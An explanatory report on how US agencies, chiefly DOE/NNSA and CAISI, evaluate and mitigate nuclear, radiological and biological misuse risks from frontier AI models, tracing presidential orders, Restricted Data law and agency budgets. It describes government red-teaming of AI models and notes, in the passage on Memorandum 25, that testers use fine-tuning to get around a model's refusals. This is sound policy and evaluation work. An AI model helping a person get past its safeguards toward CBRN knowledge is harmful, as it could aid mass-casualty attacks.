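# How governments assess and mitigate nuclear, radiological and biological misuse risks from AI

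## The risks and the agencies involved

Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons can cause mass harm, and governments have spent decades restricting access to the materials, equipment and knowledge behind them. General-purpose AI models make the knowledge harder to restrict. A model that explains physics and microbiology to students might also explain something dangerous to a person who means harm. Since about 2023, several governments and the larger AI developers have tried to find out how much models could help such a person, and how to prevent it. They focus on frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time.

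In 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security warned that AI could give hostile actors an "enhanced ability to conceptualize and conduct CBRN attacks"; Bloomberg Government's *AI's Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024) carried the first account of the warning. The abbreviation lumps together weapons that are hard to make for different reasons, and what a model could add depends on which reason applies. (Whether armed forces should put AI inside the systems that command nuclear weapons, a subject of the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), is a different question.)

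### What a model could add

For a nuclear weapon, the hard part is the material. A modern warhead is probably beyond any group without a state behind it. A crude device might not be, and Case Lackner and Kara (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, accept that such a group might manage one with information that is already public. What the group lacks is the nuclear material, which sits behind armed guards, fortified barriers and cyber defences. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), from an industry body of large AI developers, takes the same view. (Both documents come out of one series of workshops in 2025, which the Forum funded, so they count as one body of expert opinion rather than two.)

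On this account, a model would mainly help someone get access to the material. It could gather scattered public information about facilities and draw conclusions that few people would have the patience or training to reach. The experts at the workshops expected models to speed up existing threats more than to create new ones. Some were unsure how much the newest models add even to existing threats, since earlier tools could already sift large amounts of data quickly.

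A radiological weapon, such as a "dirty bomb", spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The barrier for an attacker is getting access to either a radioactive source of the kind that hospitals and industry use or a nuclear plant to sabotage. Case Lackner and Kara discuss sabotage at length. They note that the same logic applies to buildings that house high-activity sources, but exclude those buildings to keep the study manageable. Radiological risk is often covered under the same heading as nuclear risk, with most of the detail on the nuclear side.

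Physical barriers are less of an obstacle to biological weapons than to nuclear ones, and more of the difficulty lies in knowing what to do and being able to do it in a laboratory. Part of that ability is tacit, meaning that people learn it through practice and seldom write it down. When OpenAI tested its deep research model in February 2025, it ran six evaluations (structured tests of what a model knows or can do) on chemical and biological threats, several of them about troubleshooting laboratory work, and only two on radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI said it emphasized chemical and biological weapons because they have the lowest barriers to entry. It found that the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, and it judged its models to be "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. Deep research is now an old model, and only controlled experiments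 can show whether novices do better with a model than with, say, the internet alone, a difference that researchers call uplift.

An AI model that teaches the skills needed for misuse removes part of the barrier if skill is what people lack. If the main barrier is obtaining the material, guards and licences provide most of the protection and the model makes only a small difference. The Frontier Model Forum comes close to this conclusion for nuclear risks, suggesting that stress-testing the security of facilities may deserve more effort than studying what models can do.

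There are still at least two reasons to test models for nuclear risks. First, nuclear security depends partly on attackers not knowing how a given site is protected, and a model can help them find out by piecing together public fragments of information. Second, the argument about access to material applies best to terrorists. A government with its own enrichment plant already has a route to material, so help with weapon design could be worth much more to it. The 2025 workshops concentrated on theft and sabotage and revealed little about models helping governments with weapon design.

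### Secret knowledge and the Atomic Energy Act

Developers testing AI models for nuclear risk face a difficulty that hardly arises in biology. If a model gives a confident, detailed answer about part of a weapon, the answer may be wrong, correct and widely published, or correct and secret. Testers most need to know whether it is correct and secret, but only someone who already knows the secret can tell. An official who does know it cannot simply tell the company whether the answer is correct, because confirming a correct answer would reveal the secret.

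OpenAI ran two nuclear and radiological evaluations of deep research, neither of which drew on classified information. One consisted of 222 multiple-choice questions on nuclear engineering, and the other of harder questions that call for expert and tacit knowledge. The company concluded that the model could not meaningfully help anyone develop a nuclear or radiological weapon. It acknowledged that this conclusion was limited by what it could test, and that a comprehensive evaluation would need to involve the US Department of Energy. The result is fairly weak evidence, since the tests covered only the public part of the subject.

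Case Lackner and Kara argue that people can make real progress without discussing weapon design at all, by studying the security of materials and facilities instead. The Frontier Model Forum agrees, but says that facility vulnerabilities and threat scenarios are also often sensitive or classified. Without that information, it says, companies struggle to design good evaluations or to decide how capable a model must be before it counts as a risk. Focusing on security therefore reduces the secrecy problem but doesn't remove it.

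Alternatively, people who already know the secrets can test the model. In April 2024, specialists from the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, which means they posed as misusers and tried to get harmful help from it. Anthropic believed the model was the first frontier model to run in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

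The legal category behind much of this secrecy is Restricted Data. It goes back to the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, with which Congress moved atomic energy from the army to a civilian commission and, as *Security Classification of Information* recounts, kept the wartime bomb project's rigid controls on information. The current definition comes from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. As it appears in the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data*, a reference page, it covers all information about three subjects:

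- the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons;
- the production of "special nuclear material", chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium;
- the use of that material to produce energy.

Only information that the government has declassified or otherwise removed from the category falls outside.

Because the definition covers "all" such data, Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. Lawyers call this doctrine "born secret". Most other government secrets become secret only when an official decides to classify them. Zhang and Henderson point out in *AI "Born Secret"?* that the doctrine would apply even to an undergraduate who worked the information out alone. It is a crime to communicate Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that someone will use it to do so. The Attorney General can also ask a court to stop a person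 who is about to break the law.

In 1979 the U.S. government went to court to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article by Howard Morland on how the hydrogen bomb works. Morland had put the article together from interviews and public material. The government conceded that the science was public, but its lawyers argued that the article was dangerous because it brought together certain concepts that nobody had disclosed together before. The judge, with some apprehension, granted a preliminary injunction.

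That argument applies readily to AI models, since people often use them to combine scattered facts. Zhang and Henderson think that a model's answer could count as Restricted Data even if every ingredient came from a public source. For open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's filters, they think the weights themselves might be born secret. For closed models, whose developers can still block an answer, perhaps only the outputs would be born secret.

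This is a legal argument, not settled law. The *Progressive* ruling does not bind other courts, and the encyclopedia entry *Restricted Data* calls inconclusive that single courtroom test of the government's power to block publication. A careful company still has reason to worry, because under this reading it might create Restricted Data by pushing a model hard to see whether it could work out a weapon design. No comparable statute makes biological knowledge secret from the moment it is created, which is one reason companies can do much more of their biological testing themselves.

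### The US agencies

The same split between secret and open knowledge goes some way to explaining how the United States has divided the work.

The US Department of Energy (DOE) holds the country's nuclear secrets. It includes the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which the Future of Life Institute describes as a semi-autonomous agency that Congress established in 2000. NNSA maintains the nuclear weapons stockpile, works against the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and keeps teams ready to respond to stolen radioactive material and improvised nuclear devices. Its work on nuclear and radiological terrorism began long before chatbots became a concern. DOE's national laboratories, including Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, employ the weapon scientists who can judge whether an AI model's answers about nuclear weapons are correct.

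The Department of Energy's undated web page *AI* describes DOE as leading the government's testing of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk, through NNSA, and as coordinating with other agencies on chemical and biological threats. The page predates June 2026, when the president withdrew the 2024 memorandum that had given DOE the nuclear task.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the main point of contact for AI companies. It was named the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. In September 2026 an executive order made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI, as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. The name on CAISI's NIST home page is now *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super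 Intelligence (CAISSI)*, but most documents use the older name, CAISI.

CAISI signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations that focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Those examples don't include nuclear weapons, which is unsurprising because the evaluations are unclassified.

The National Security Agency (NSA), best known for signals intelligence, runs an AI Security Center that helps protect American AI technology from theft and attack. A presidential order of June 2026 also made the NSA's director responsible for deciding which models are "covered frontier models", according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). The director decides using a classified benchmark of cyber capability, so a model that was dangerous in biology but mediocre at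 hacking would apparently not qualify.

Staff at the Department of Homeland Security's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office prepared the department's 2024 report on AI and CBRN threats, according to MeriTalk. That office no longer exists. In May 2026, the specialist blog Chemical Facility Security News reported in *DHS CWMD Office to Close* (2026) that the department had divided the office's functions, money and staff among other units, with a civil servant to coordinate what remained.

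The Department of Health and Human Services runs federal public health work and funds much of the country's biomedical research, so it has expertise in disease and laboratories that the security agencies mostly lack. NIST does not name the department among the agencies that CAISI coordinates with, but it does not present that list as complete.

### Evaluation, mitigation and five questions

Evaluating a model shows what it can do, but lowering the risk takes separate measures, called mitigations. A developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests, remove dangerous material from its training data, limit who has access, or run a classifier, a separate AI system that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless. Governments can also act outside the model, by putting better locks on radioactive sources or requiring sellers to screen purchases of biological materials. Those two measures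 work just as well against someone who uses an open-weight model or no model at all.

Anthropic's work with NNSA is an example of moving from assessment to mitigation. NNSA staff red-teamed Claude models for a year in a secure environment before the two sides began building a mitigation together. NNSA gave the company a curated set of indicators for distinguishing conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy or medicine. With red-teaming alone, the government would have learned more about the risk without reducing it.

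It is easy, then, to mistake an early stage of this work for the whole of it. Five questions help to keep the stages apart:

1. Did anyone with the authority to do so assign the task?
2. Did anyone fund it?
3. Did the agency perform it?
4. Did the agency report the result, at least to the people who needed it?
5. Did anyone act on the result?

An agency can be assigned a task without having the money for it. Orders, memoranda and statutes usually record only the assignment. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), for example, gives many agencies tasks with deadlines of 90 or 120 days, all of them "subject to the availability of appropriations". Budget records partly fill this gap, as long as requests, which show what an agency hoped for, are not confused with appropriations, which show what Congress granted. Even an appropriation often covers a programme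 too broad to show how much was spent on testing AI models.

Agency reports and web pages provide evidence of how well agencies perform, but it is often limited. DOE's web page on AI describes the department as the leader of nuclear and radiological testing but does not name any model it tested or any result it found. Developers' accounts are a useful check because developers took part in the work and know whether they changed a product afterwards, though they also have an interest in making the partnership look good. Outside reviewers have less of a stake and can compare promises with results across several agencies, to the extent that they can access the records. Other governments' arrangements mainly show that the work could be divided differently.

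Capability tests and controlled experiments help to estimate how large the risk is, and so whether a mitigation was worth having. They do not measure whether NNSA or CAISI did its job, even when they find that a model helps novices in the laboratory.

Secrecy limits all of this evidence, especially on nuclear risks. NSPM-11 provides for a classified annex, and detailed results from testing AI models for nuclear risks would almost certainly be classified too. Where the public record shows no test, the agency may have done none, or it may have tested in secret. A gap in the public record therefore doesn't establish whether a test took place.

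## Presidential orders: what was assigned in the United States and what was withdrawn

Two presidents, rather than Congress, gave US agencies their main public assignments for testing AI models for CBRN risks. Joe Biden issued an executive order in October 2023 and a national security memorandum in October 2024. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office but left the memorandum in force until June 2026. He replaced the memorandum three days after signing his own executive order.

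Executive orders and national security memoranda are both instructions from the president to federal agencies. An executive order is published in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette. A national security memorandum goes to a list of named officials and may have a secret annex. Neither needs a vote, so a later president can withdraw either one with a sentence. Both usually end with a clause that bars anyone from enforcing them in court, as the two 2026 documents do. If an agency missed a deadline to test a model, no outsider could use the president's order to force it to run the test.

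### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The text, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), covers subjects from civil rights to workers' interests. CBRN weapons take up a small part of it, but they appear in one of its basic definitions. The order's tightest rules applied to "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that are good at seriously dangerous tasks or could easily be modified to become so. The first example of such a task is making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use a CBRN weapon. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards.

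Section 4.1(b) gave the Secretary of Energy 270 days, until 26 July 2024, to plan a set of evaluation tools and testbeds (facilities for running controlled tests). At a minimum, DOE had to develop tools to test whether a model could produce outputs that amounted to nuclear, nonproliferation, biological, chemical, critical-infrastructure or energy-security threats. It also had to develop guardrails against those threats. The list omits radiological threats, which the order covers elsewhere under the CBRN heading. DOE had to write the plan, but it had to carry it out only as far as the law and "available appropriations" allowed.

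Section 4.4 dealt with CBRN threats, "with a particular focus on biological weapons". It gave the Department of Homeland Security 180 days, until 27 April 2024, to evaluate how people might misuse AI to develop or produce such weapons. The department had to consult experts from DOE, AI companies, universities and independent testing groups, then tell the president which types of model might present CBRN risks and recommend how to regulate or oversee them. The department's 2024 report on AI and CBRN threats resulted from this work.

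The rest of section 4.4 covered biology. The Secretary of Defense had 120 days to hire the National Academies, which advise the government on science, to study how AI could raise or lower biological risks. The White House science office had 180 days to set up a framework for screening orders of synthetic nucleic acids, the made-to-order DNA and RNA that laboratories buy. The framework would have sellers check each order and the customer's identity. NIST would work with the industry on the technical details.

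Most of the tasks in Biden's order went to agencies, but section 4.2 also put a duty on companies. Biden used the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence, to have the Commerce Department collect reports from developers. Developers had to describe their training plans, how they protected their models from theft and how the models performed in red-team tests. Until NIST wrote guidance on red-teaming, a report had to include the results of any tests of whether a model lowered the barriers to biological weapons for non-state groups.

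The interim threshold for these reports was 10^26 computing operations in training. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, it was 10^23, a thousand times lower, so a fairly small biology model could fall under the rule when a chatbot of the same size would not.

Trump, who had campaigned on repealing the order, revoked it on 20 January 2025, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of his AI policy. The deadlines above had all passed by then, so the revocation did not excuse any agency from its first delivery. It ended the order's continuing requirements that companies report and that DOE build and improve its testing tools.

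### National Security Memorandum 25

By that time DOE had a second, more exact instruction. Section 4.8 of the 2023 order had called for a memorandum on AI and national security. Biden signed it on 24 October 2024 as the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), usually called National Security Memorandum 25. It was a separate document from the 2023 order and remained in force after Trump revoked that order. Trump's own memorandum of June 2026 expressly rescinds Memorandum 25, which would have been unnecessary if it had already lapsed.

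Section 3.3 made the Commerce Department, acting through the AI Safety Institute (now CAISI), the main point of contact for AI developers. Commerce also had to build a lasting capability to lead "voluntary unclassified pre-deployment safety testing" of frontier models. The testing covered cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and the risk of models acting on their own, "not including nuclear risk", which was assigned to DOE. Other agencies would add classified tests in their own fields. Companies were not required to submit models for testing.

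The institute had until 22 April 2025 to run its first tests, which had to cover at least two frontier models before their release, "subject to private sector cooperation". The tests would check, among other things, whether the models could speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons. The institute would then share its findings, and any mitigations it thought appropriate, with the developers, other agencies and the president's national security adviser. By the same date, it had to publish guidance for developers on measuring these capabilities, building mitigations and checking that the mitigations worked.

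Biden's White House also required any agency that ran or paid for safety tests to give the institute the results within 30 days, subject to the rules on classified information. If an agency concluded that someone could use a model to do significant harm to public safety, the institute had to give the developer that finding and recommendations for reducing the risk. The institute also had to send the president a yearly report, the first by 21 July 2025. The report had to cover the findings, whether any model had needed mitigation, how well the mitigation worked, and whether the testing methods were good enough. It would help show whether assessment led to action, but section 3.3 did not require the institute to publish it.

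DOE's nuclear task was more demanding. Working mainly through NNSA, and closely with the institute and the NSA, DOE had to "seek to develop" a way to test quickly and systematically whether models could create or worsen nuclear and radiological risks. This time the text names radiological risk. The task included:

- computing facilities for both classified and unclassified tests, including tests that use Restricted Data and classified information about threats;
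- automated evaluations, with regular updates;
- an interface through which human experts could red-team a model;
- technical and legal arrangements for moving models into these facilities quickly and securely, whether the models came from the government or a company or had open weights.

DOE's testers had access to Restricted Data, so they could check answers that companies cannot check themselves. DOE also had to test models unmodified and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning (further training on selected material) or other changes that might improve their performance. Testers learn little about a model's knowledge when it refuses to answer, and fine-tuning is one way to get around refusals.

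The arrangement for classified testing of chemical and biological risks was looser. Section 3.3(g) said "the United States Government" would advance these evaluations, but put no single agency in charge of running them. DOE, Homeland Security and the institute had until 22 May 2025 to draw up a roadmap covering which tests to do first, how to protect sensitive information, and how to keep the tests from being mistaken for work on offensive weapons, a concern because the United States has renounced biological weapons. Homeland Security would supply information about threats and help interpret results. DOE had until 21 July 2025 to start a pilot project with the facilities and expertise for classified chemical and biological tests.

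Nuclear testing therefore had a lead agency, a date for a first evaluation and a yearly report, while classified biological testing had only a roadmap and a pilot. This is a little odd, given that the 2023 order emphasized biological weapons and developers regard biology as the more immediate risk. The institute's unclassified tests filled part of the gap, since less of biology than of nuclear science is secret.

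Section 3.3(g) also assigned mitigation work. Several agencies, including the Department of Health and Human Services, had until 21 June 2025 to support the use of AI and powerful computers for biosecurity. This included better screening of synthetic DNA orders and screening of the work that customers send to "cloud labs", which run experiments remotely. The National Science Foundation had to try to bring universities and publishers together by 22 April 2025 to agree on voluntary standards for publishing biological and chemical models and data.

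### The nuclear deadlines

The deadlines in Memorandum 25 run from 24 October 2024. DOE's testing capability was due within 120 days, by 21 February 2025, and its first evaluation of a frontier model within 180 days, by 22 April 2025. The first yearly assessment for the president was due within 270 days, by 21 July 2025.

DOE also had to finish the first evaluation within 30 days of NNSA receiving the model. Because the evaluation was due by 22 April 2025 in any case, NNSA would have had the full 30 days only if a developer delivered the model by 23 March. A model delivered on 10 April would have left NNSA 12 days.

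Thirty days is short for work that involves security clearances and classified computers, but the limit was easier to meet than it looks because it started to run only when NNSA had the model "at an appropriate classification level". Time that a company and the government spent negotiating or preparing a secure facility did not count, and if no company offered a model, the 30 days never began. DOE could presumably have met the April deadline with an open-weight model, which needs no developer's cooperation. The text refers to "a frontier AI model", so one was enough for the first round, and there was no minimum for later years.

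The yearly assessment had to include a summary of every nuclear and radiological evaluation from the previous 12 months, comments on whether the methods were adequate, and a recommendation on whether corrective action was needed, including steps to prevent the release of Restricted Data. DOE would send it to the president through the national security adviser. Section 3.3 did not require a public version, so people outside the government might not have been able to tell whether the three deadlines were met unless officials or developers disclosed the work.

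All three dates fell after Trump took office, so his administration inherited the whole task. He rescinded Memorandum 25 on 5 June 2026, after the first deadline for every dated CBRN task in section 3.3 had passed. The last of these deadlines was 17 April 2026, for guidance on computer-based biological and chemical research. The rescission ended the yearly reports after a single round, because DOE's second assessment would have been due by 21 July 2026.

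### The AI Action Plan and Executive Order 14409

In July 2025, while Memorandum 25 was still in force, the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan. The Plan's three pillars were innovation, infrastructure and international diplomacy, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* on the June 2026 memorandum. The Plan recommended that CAISI lead the evaluation of frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with developers and with agencies that have expertise in cyber and CBRN threats. It also recommended that CAISI, national security agencies and research institutions keep these evaluations up to date.

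The Plan was a list of recommended actions, without the deadlines and yearly reports of Memorandum 25. It put CAISI in the lead and did not repeat that nuclear risk belonged to DOE. The two texts are compatible, since DOE is the obvious agency with nuclear expertise, and both remained in place for the next ten months. Trump has not withdrawn the Plan, and the June 2026 fact sheet lists it among his achievements. It is the closest thing to a current public White House assignment on CBRN testing, though a weak one.

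Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. The order is mostly about cybersecurity, including the defence of government computers and a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws. Section 3, on frontier models, gave three departments 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to set up two things. The departments are the Treasury, the Department of War (the current name of the Defense Department) acting through the NSA, and Homeland Security acting through its cybersecurity agency.

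One assignment was a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, with a threshold above which a model becomes a covered frontier model. Before deciding which models qualify, the NSA's director must consult officials who mainly work on cybersecurity, technology and defence. The other was a voluntary framework under which developers could ask the government whether a model qualifies and give it access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". Developers could also work with the government to choose those partners, so that operators of critical infrastructure could strengthen their defences early.

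The order does not contain the words nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical. It does not name DOE either, although the three departments must coordinate with "other agencies, as appropriate", which could include DOE. NIST, which houses CAISI, has a consulting role. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the Congressional Research Service's explanation of the order for Congress, likewise describes coverage as depending on a model's cyber capabilities.

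The 30-day period in this order differs from the one in Memorandum 25. The memorandum gave NNSA 30 days to finish a nuclear evaluation, whereas under the order the government can expect early access for at most 30 days, mainly for cybersecurity purposes. NNSA could use that access to run nuclear evaluations if the agencies agreed, but the order does not require this.

The most capable general-purpose models tend to be good at many technical subjects, so one with dangerous knowledge of biology will often be good at hacking too, and the NSA's director may designate it under the cyber threshold. Specialized biology models are the most likely to escape designation. The 2023 order had a separate, much lower reporting threshold for these models, but Executive Order 14409 has no equivalent.

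### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework on time, or close to it. On 3 August 2026 a White House official confirmed that it was final but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. On 4 August officials went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. That evening, Forlini (2026) wrote in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish it.

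Most of what the public knows about the framework's contents comes from people who heard about those meetings, as reported in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). By their account, the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, which exempts open models. It does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". During the 30-day review, the government would keep models in high-security environments, limit which employees could use them and log their access. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part, with no single office in charge.

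If that account is right, the framework could cover more than the order behind it. The order's threshold concerns cyber capabilities, but the undefined phrase "national security risks" could easily include help with a biological or nuclear weapon. If it does, CBRN testing might already be part of the review. The phrase might equally be a loose description of the cyber threshold. Nobody outside the meetings can tell without the text, and the participants may not have had a definition either.

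Attempts to get the framework's text have mostly failed. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued federal agencies for records under the Freedom of Information Act, as Hale (2026) reported on 3 September in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The government responded quickly with 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) qualified its headline with the words "Very partly". According to CBS News, the White House had still not released the framework on 10 September. It remained unreleased on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed what was unclear, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question matters for any other country that hopes to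 run its own CBRN tests before a model's release.

The government had also reached an agreement with Protect Democracy in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director later wrote to the group declining to produce key documents despite the agreement. There was no sign of a public version by early December 2026.

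It is also unclear how voluntary the framework is. Under Executive Order 14409, nothing in section 3 authorizes mandatory licensing of new models. The Center for American Progress argues that the framework is voluntary in name only, because the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models ten days after Trump signed the order, which removed them from public access. If companies feel obliged to take part, the government will probably see most leading closed models before release.

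### NSPM-11

Section 3(f) of Trump's NSPM-11, dated 5 June 2026, "rescinds and replaces" Biden's "National Security Memorandum-25 and associated guidance". From that date, Memorandum 25 no longer required DOE's nuclear testing, the roadmap for classified chemical and biological tests, or CAISI's yearly report.

The replacement, NSPM-11, has a different purpose. Most of it is about getting AI to the armed forces and intelligence agencies quickly, from several suppliers, and making sure that no supplier can switch it off. The Trump White House's fact sheet gives two reasons for dropping Memorandum 25: it burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates", and it made the government dependent on single vendors. Neither reason concerns testing models for CBRN misuse. The administration may have dropped the testing tasks simply because they were in a document it disliked for other reasons.

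The public text of NSPM-11 does not assign anyone to test AI models for CBRN misuse, and it does not contain the words nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical. It is not addressed to Commerce or Health and Human Services, which both received Memorandum 25. It is addressed to the Secretary of Energy, who has a part in six of its tasks, including a plan for secure computing facilities and the use of AI in national security missions.

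Under section 4(c), DOE, the Department of War, the intelligence director and the NSA had until 3 October 2026 to form partnerships with willing companies, which may include "joint AI red-team exercises". The stated aim is to protect American AI from theft and attack, including "distillation", in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers. Testers in such exercises look for ways to steal or break a model, whereas in CBRN exercises they look for dangerous help in its answers. The same experts and facilities could do some of both, but the White House asked only for the security exercises, so section 4(c) does not replace CBRN testing.

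Section 5(f) gave the Department of War (through the NSA) and the intelligence director the same deadline to submit standard methods for national security "Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation". The phrase is broad, but the methods seem to be for AI that the government uses. NSPM-11 uses almost the same words elsewhere for checks that the government's own AI systems are reliable and secure, and this passage mentions the upkeep of "high-security AI systems". Neither DOE nor CAISI has a named role in writing the methods.

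Even so, the government may still be testing models for nuclear risks. NSPM-11 provides for a classified annex on "sensitive national security issues", due by 3 September 2026, which could include the nuclear task. Memorandum 25 also had a classified annex, but the Biden administration put the nuclear task in the public part, so the assignment itself did not need to be secret in 2024. That makes the new annex somewhat less likely to contain the task, though the two administrations could easily disagree about what to publish.

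Section 7(a) of NSPM-11 also preserves the authority that departments have by law. Congress made NNSA responsible for work against the spread of nuclear weapons, and NNSA officials can reasonably treat testing a chatbot for weapons knowledge as part of that work. They began red-teaming a Claude model in April 2024, six months before Biden signed Memorandum 25, though they already had the backing of the 2023 order. CAISI likewise describes biosecurity and chemical weapons evaluations as part of its job, and the Commerce Department can continue them without a memorandum.

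DOE and CAISI will probably keep their division of work too, because the Atomic Energy Act is unchanged and the weapon scientists still work for DOE. CAISI would find it very hard to take over the classified tests of AI models for nuclear risks.

The phrase "associated guidance" in section 3(f) is less clear. It most likely refers to the framework that accompanied Memorandum 25 and set rules for the government's own use of AI in national security. It could also cover the guidance on measuring biological and chemical risks that CAISI's predecessor had to write for developers. That guidance partly built on work under the 2023 order, and it is not obvious whether it counts as "associated" with the memorandum. Voluntary testing agreements between CAISI and companies should be unaffected, because they are not guidance in any ordinary sense.

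From October 2023 until June 2026, at least one public presidential order or memorandum always required DOE to evaluate AI models for nuclear threats. None does now. DOE may still test a model within 30 days, write to the president every year and share its results with CAISI, but no public text requires it to. This makes it easier for an official to argue for spending the money on something else, and leaves members of Congress without a public deadline to cite if they ask why no evaluation took place.

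The table lists the main tasks in date order. A "no" in the last column means that the public instruction has ended, though the agency may still be doing the work.

| Task | Agency | Deadline | Does the public assignment still stand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Executive Order 14110 (2023)** | | | |
| Collect developers' reports, including red-team results | Commerce | 28 January 2024, then continuing | No; ended 20 January 2025 |
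| Evaluate AI's potential for CBRN misuse and report to the president | Homeland Security | 27 April 2024 | No; ended 20 January 2025 |
| Plan evaluation tools and testbeds for nuclear, biological, chemical and other threats | DOE | 26 July 2024 | No; ended 20 January 2025 |
| **Memorandum 25 (2024)** | | | |
| Build classified and unclassified testing for nuclear and radiological risks | DOE, through NNSA | 21 February 2025 | No; ended 5 June 2026 |
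| Complete a first nuclear and radiological evaluation, within 30 days of receiving the model | DOE | 22 April 2025 | No; ended 5 June 2026 |
| Test at least two frontier models before release, including for biological and chemical risks | Commerce, through CAISI's predecessor | 22 April 2025 | No; ended 5 June 2026 |
| Draw up a roadmap for classified chemical and biological tests | DOE, Homeland Security and CAISI's predecessor | 22 May 2025 | No; ended 5 June 2026 |
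| Start a pilot project for classified chemical and biological tests | DOE | 21 July 2025 | No; ended 5 June 2026 |
| Report test findings to the president | DOE and CAISI's predecessor, separately | 21 July 2025, then yearly | No; ended 5 June 2026 |
| **AI Action Plan (2025)** | | | |
| Lead evaluations of frontier models for national security risks, including CBRN | CAISI, with other agencies | None | Yes, but only as a recommendation |
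| **Executive Order 14409 (2026)** | | | |
| Set up a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities | Treasury, War (NSA) and Homeland Security | 1 August 2026 | Yes, but with no CBRN task |
| Design a voluntary framework for early access to models | Treasury, War (NSA) and Homeland Security | 1 August 2026 | Yes; the framework is unpublished and its coverage of CBRN risks unknown |
| **NSPM-11 (2026)** | | | |
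| Issue a classified annex | None named | 3 September 2026 | Yes; contents secret |
| Submit standard testing methods for national security AI | War (NSA) and the intelligence director | 3 October 2026 | Yes, but with no CBRN task in the public text |

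## Agency records on nuclear and radiological testing

The Department of Energy (DOE) describes itself on a web page as the leader of nuclear and radiological testing, but the page is hard to date. Its only date, 3 June 2025, appears beside a list of blog posts and may not apply to the rest of the page. The page was online by March 2026, so it cannot show whether DOE still considers itself the lead now that Memorandum 25 is no longer in effect.

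The Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission*, an announcement about Memorandum 25, lists what the memorandum directed DOE to do. The first instruction is to "lead, via NNSA, the safety testing and systematic evaluations" of frontier models. The later web page has nearly the same sentence, with "leads" in place of "lead", so it seems to be the instruction put in the present tense. This is decent evidence that DOE accepted the job, but very weak evidence of how much of the job it did. Budget documents and testimony to Congress are more useful because officials had to explain in them what the money was for.

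### The office in charge

Within NNSA, the Office of Counterterrorism and Counterproliferation is responsible for this work. The office runs the Nuclear Emergency Support Team, which responds to threats such as a stolen warhead or a dirty bomb. The office also does nuclear forensics, working out where a device or smuggled material came from. One of its subprogrammes, Nuclear Threat Science, studies the devices that a terrorist or a hostile state might build, including radiological ones. The Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, which supports its 2027 budget request, calls this subprogramme NNSA's lead for understanding how AI is changing the threat from weapons of mass destruction.

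The subprogramme is well suited to the task because its scientists already judge whether an improvised device would work, and judging whether a model's answer would work is a similar skill. They also have classified computers and exchange classified information with Britain and France under defence agreements. DOE wants them to advise decision-makers on both open-source and proprietary language models. They also study how AI could improve the nuclear capability of an "adversary", a word that covers governments as well as terrorists. The 2025 expert workshops produced little on models helping governments design weapons, but NNSA evidently counts it as part of the problem.

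DOE is also concerned that AI tools could undermine current standards of information security. Officials decide what to keep secret partly by estimating how much a reader could work out from what stays public, and a model that is good at combining scattered facts could make those estimates wrong. For 2027, DOE asked for more analysts to study this and to develop mitigations for any threat they find. These might include changes to what the government publishes.

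Most of the technical work takes place at the national laboratories. Five of them support Nuclear Threat Science, which relies especially on those that design nuclear weapons. The counterterrorism office had $498.3 million for 2026, of which Lawrence Livermore received $98.1 million and Los Alamos $89.0 million, together more than a third. Those sums cover all the work the two laboratories do for the office, including but not limited to AI.

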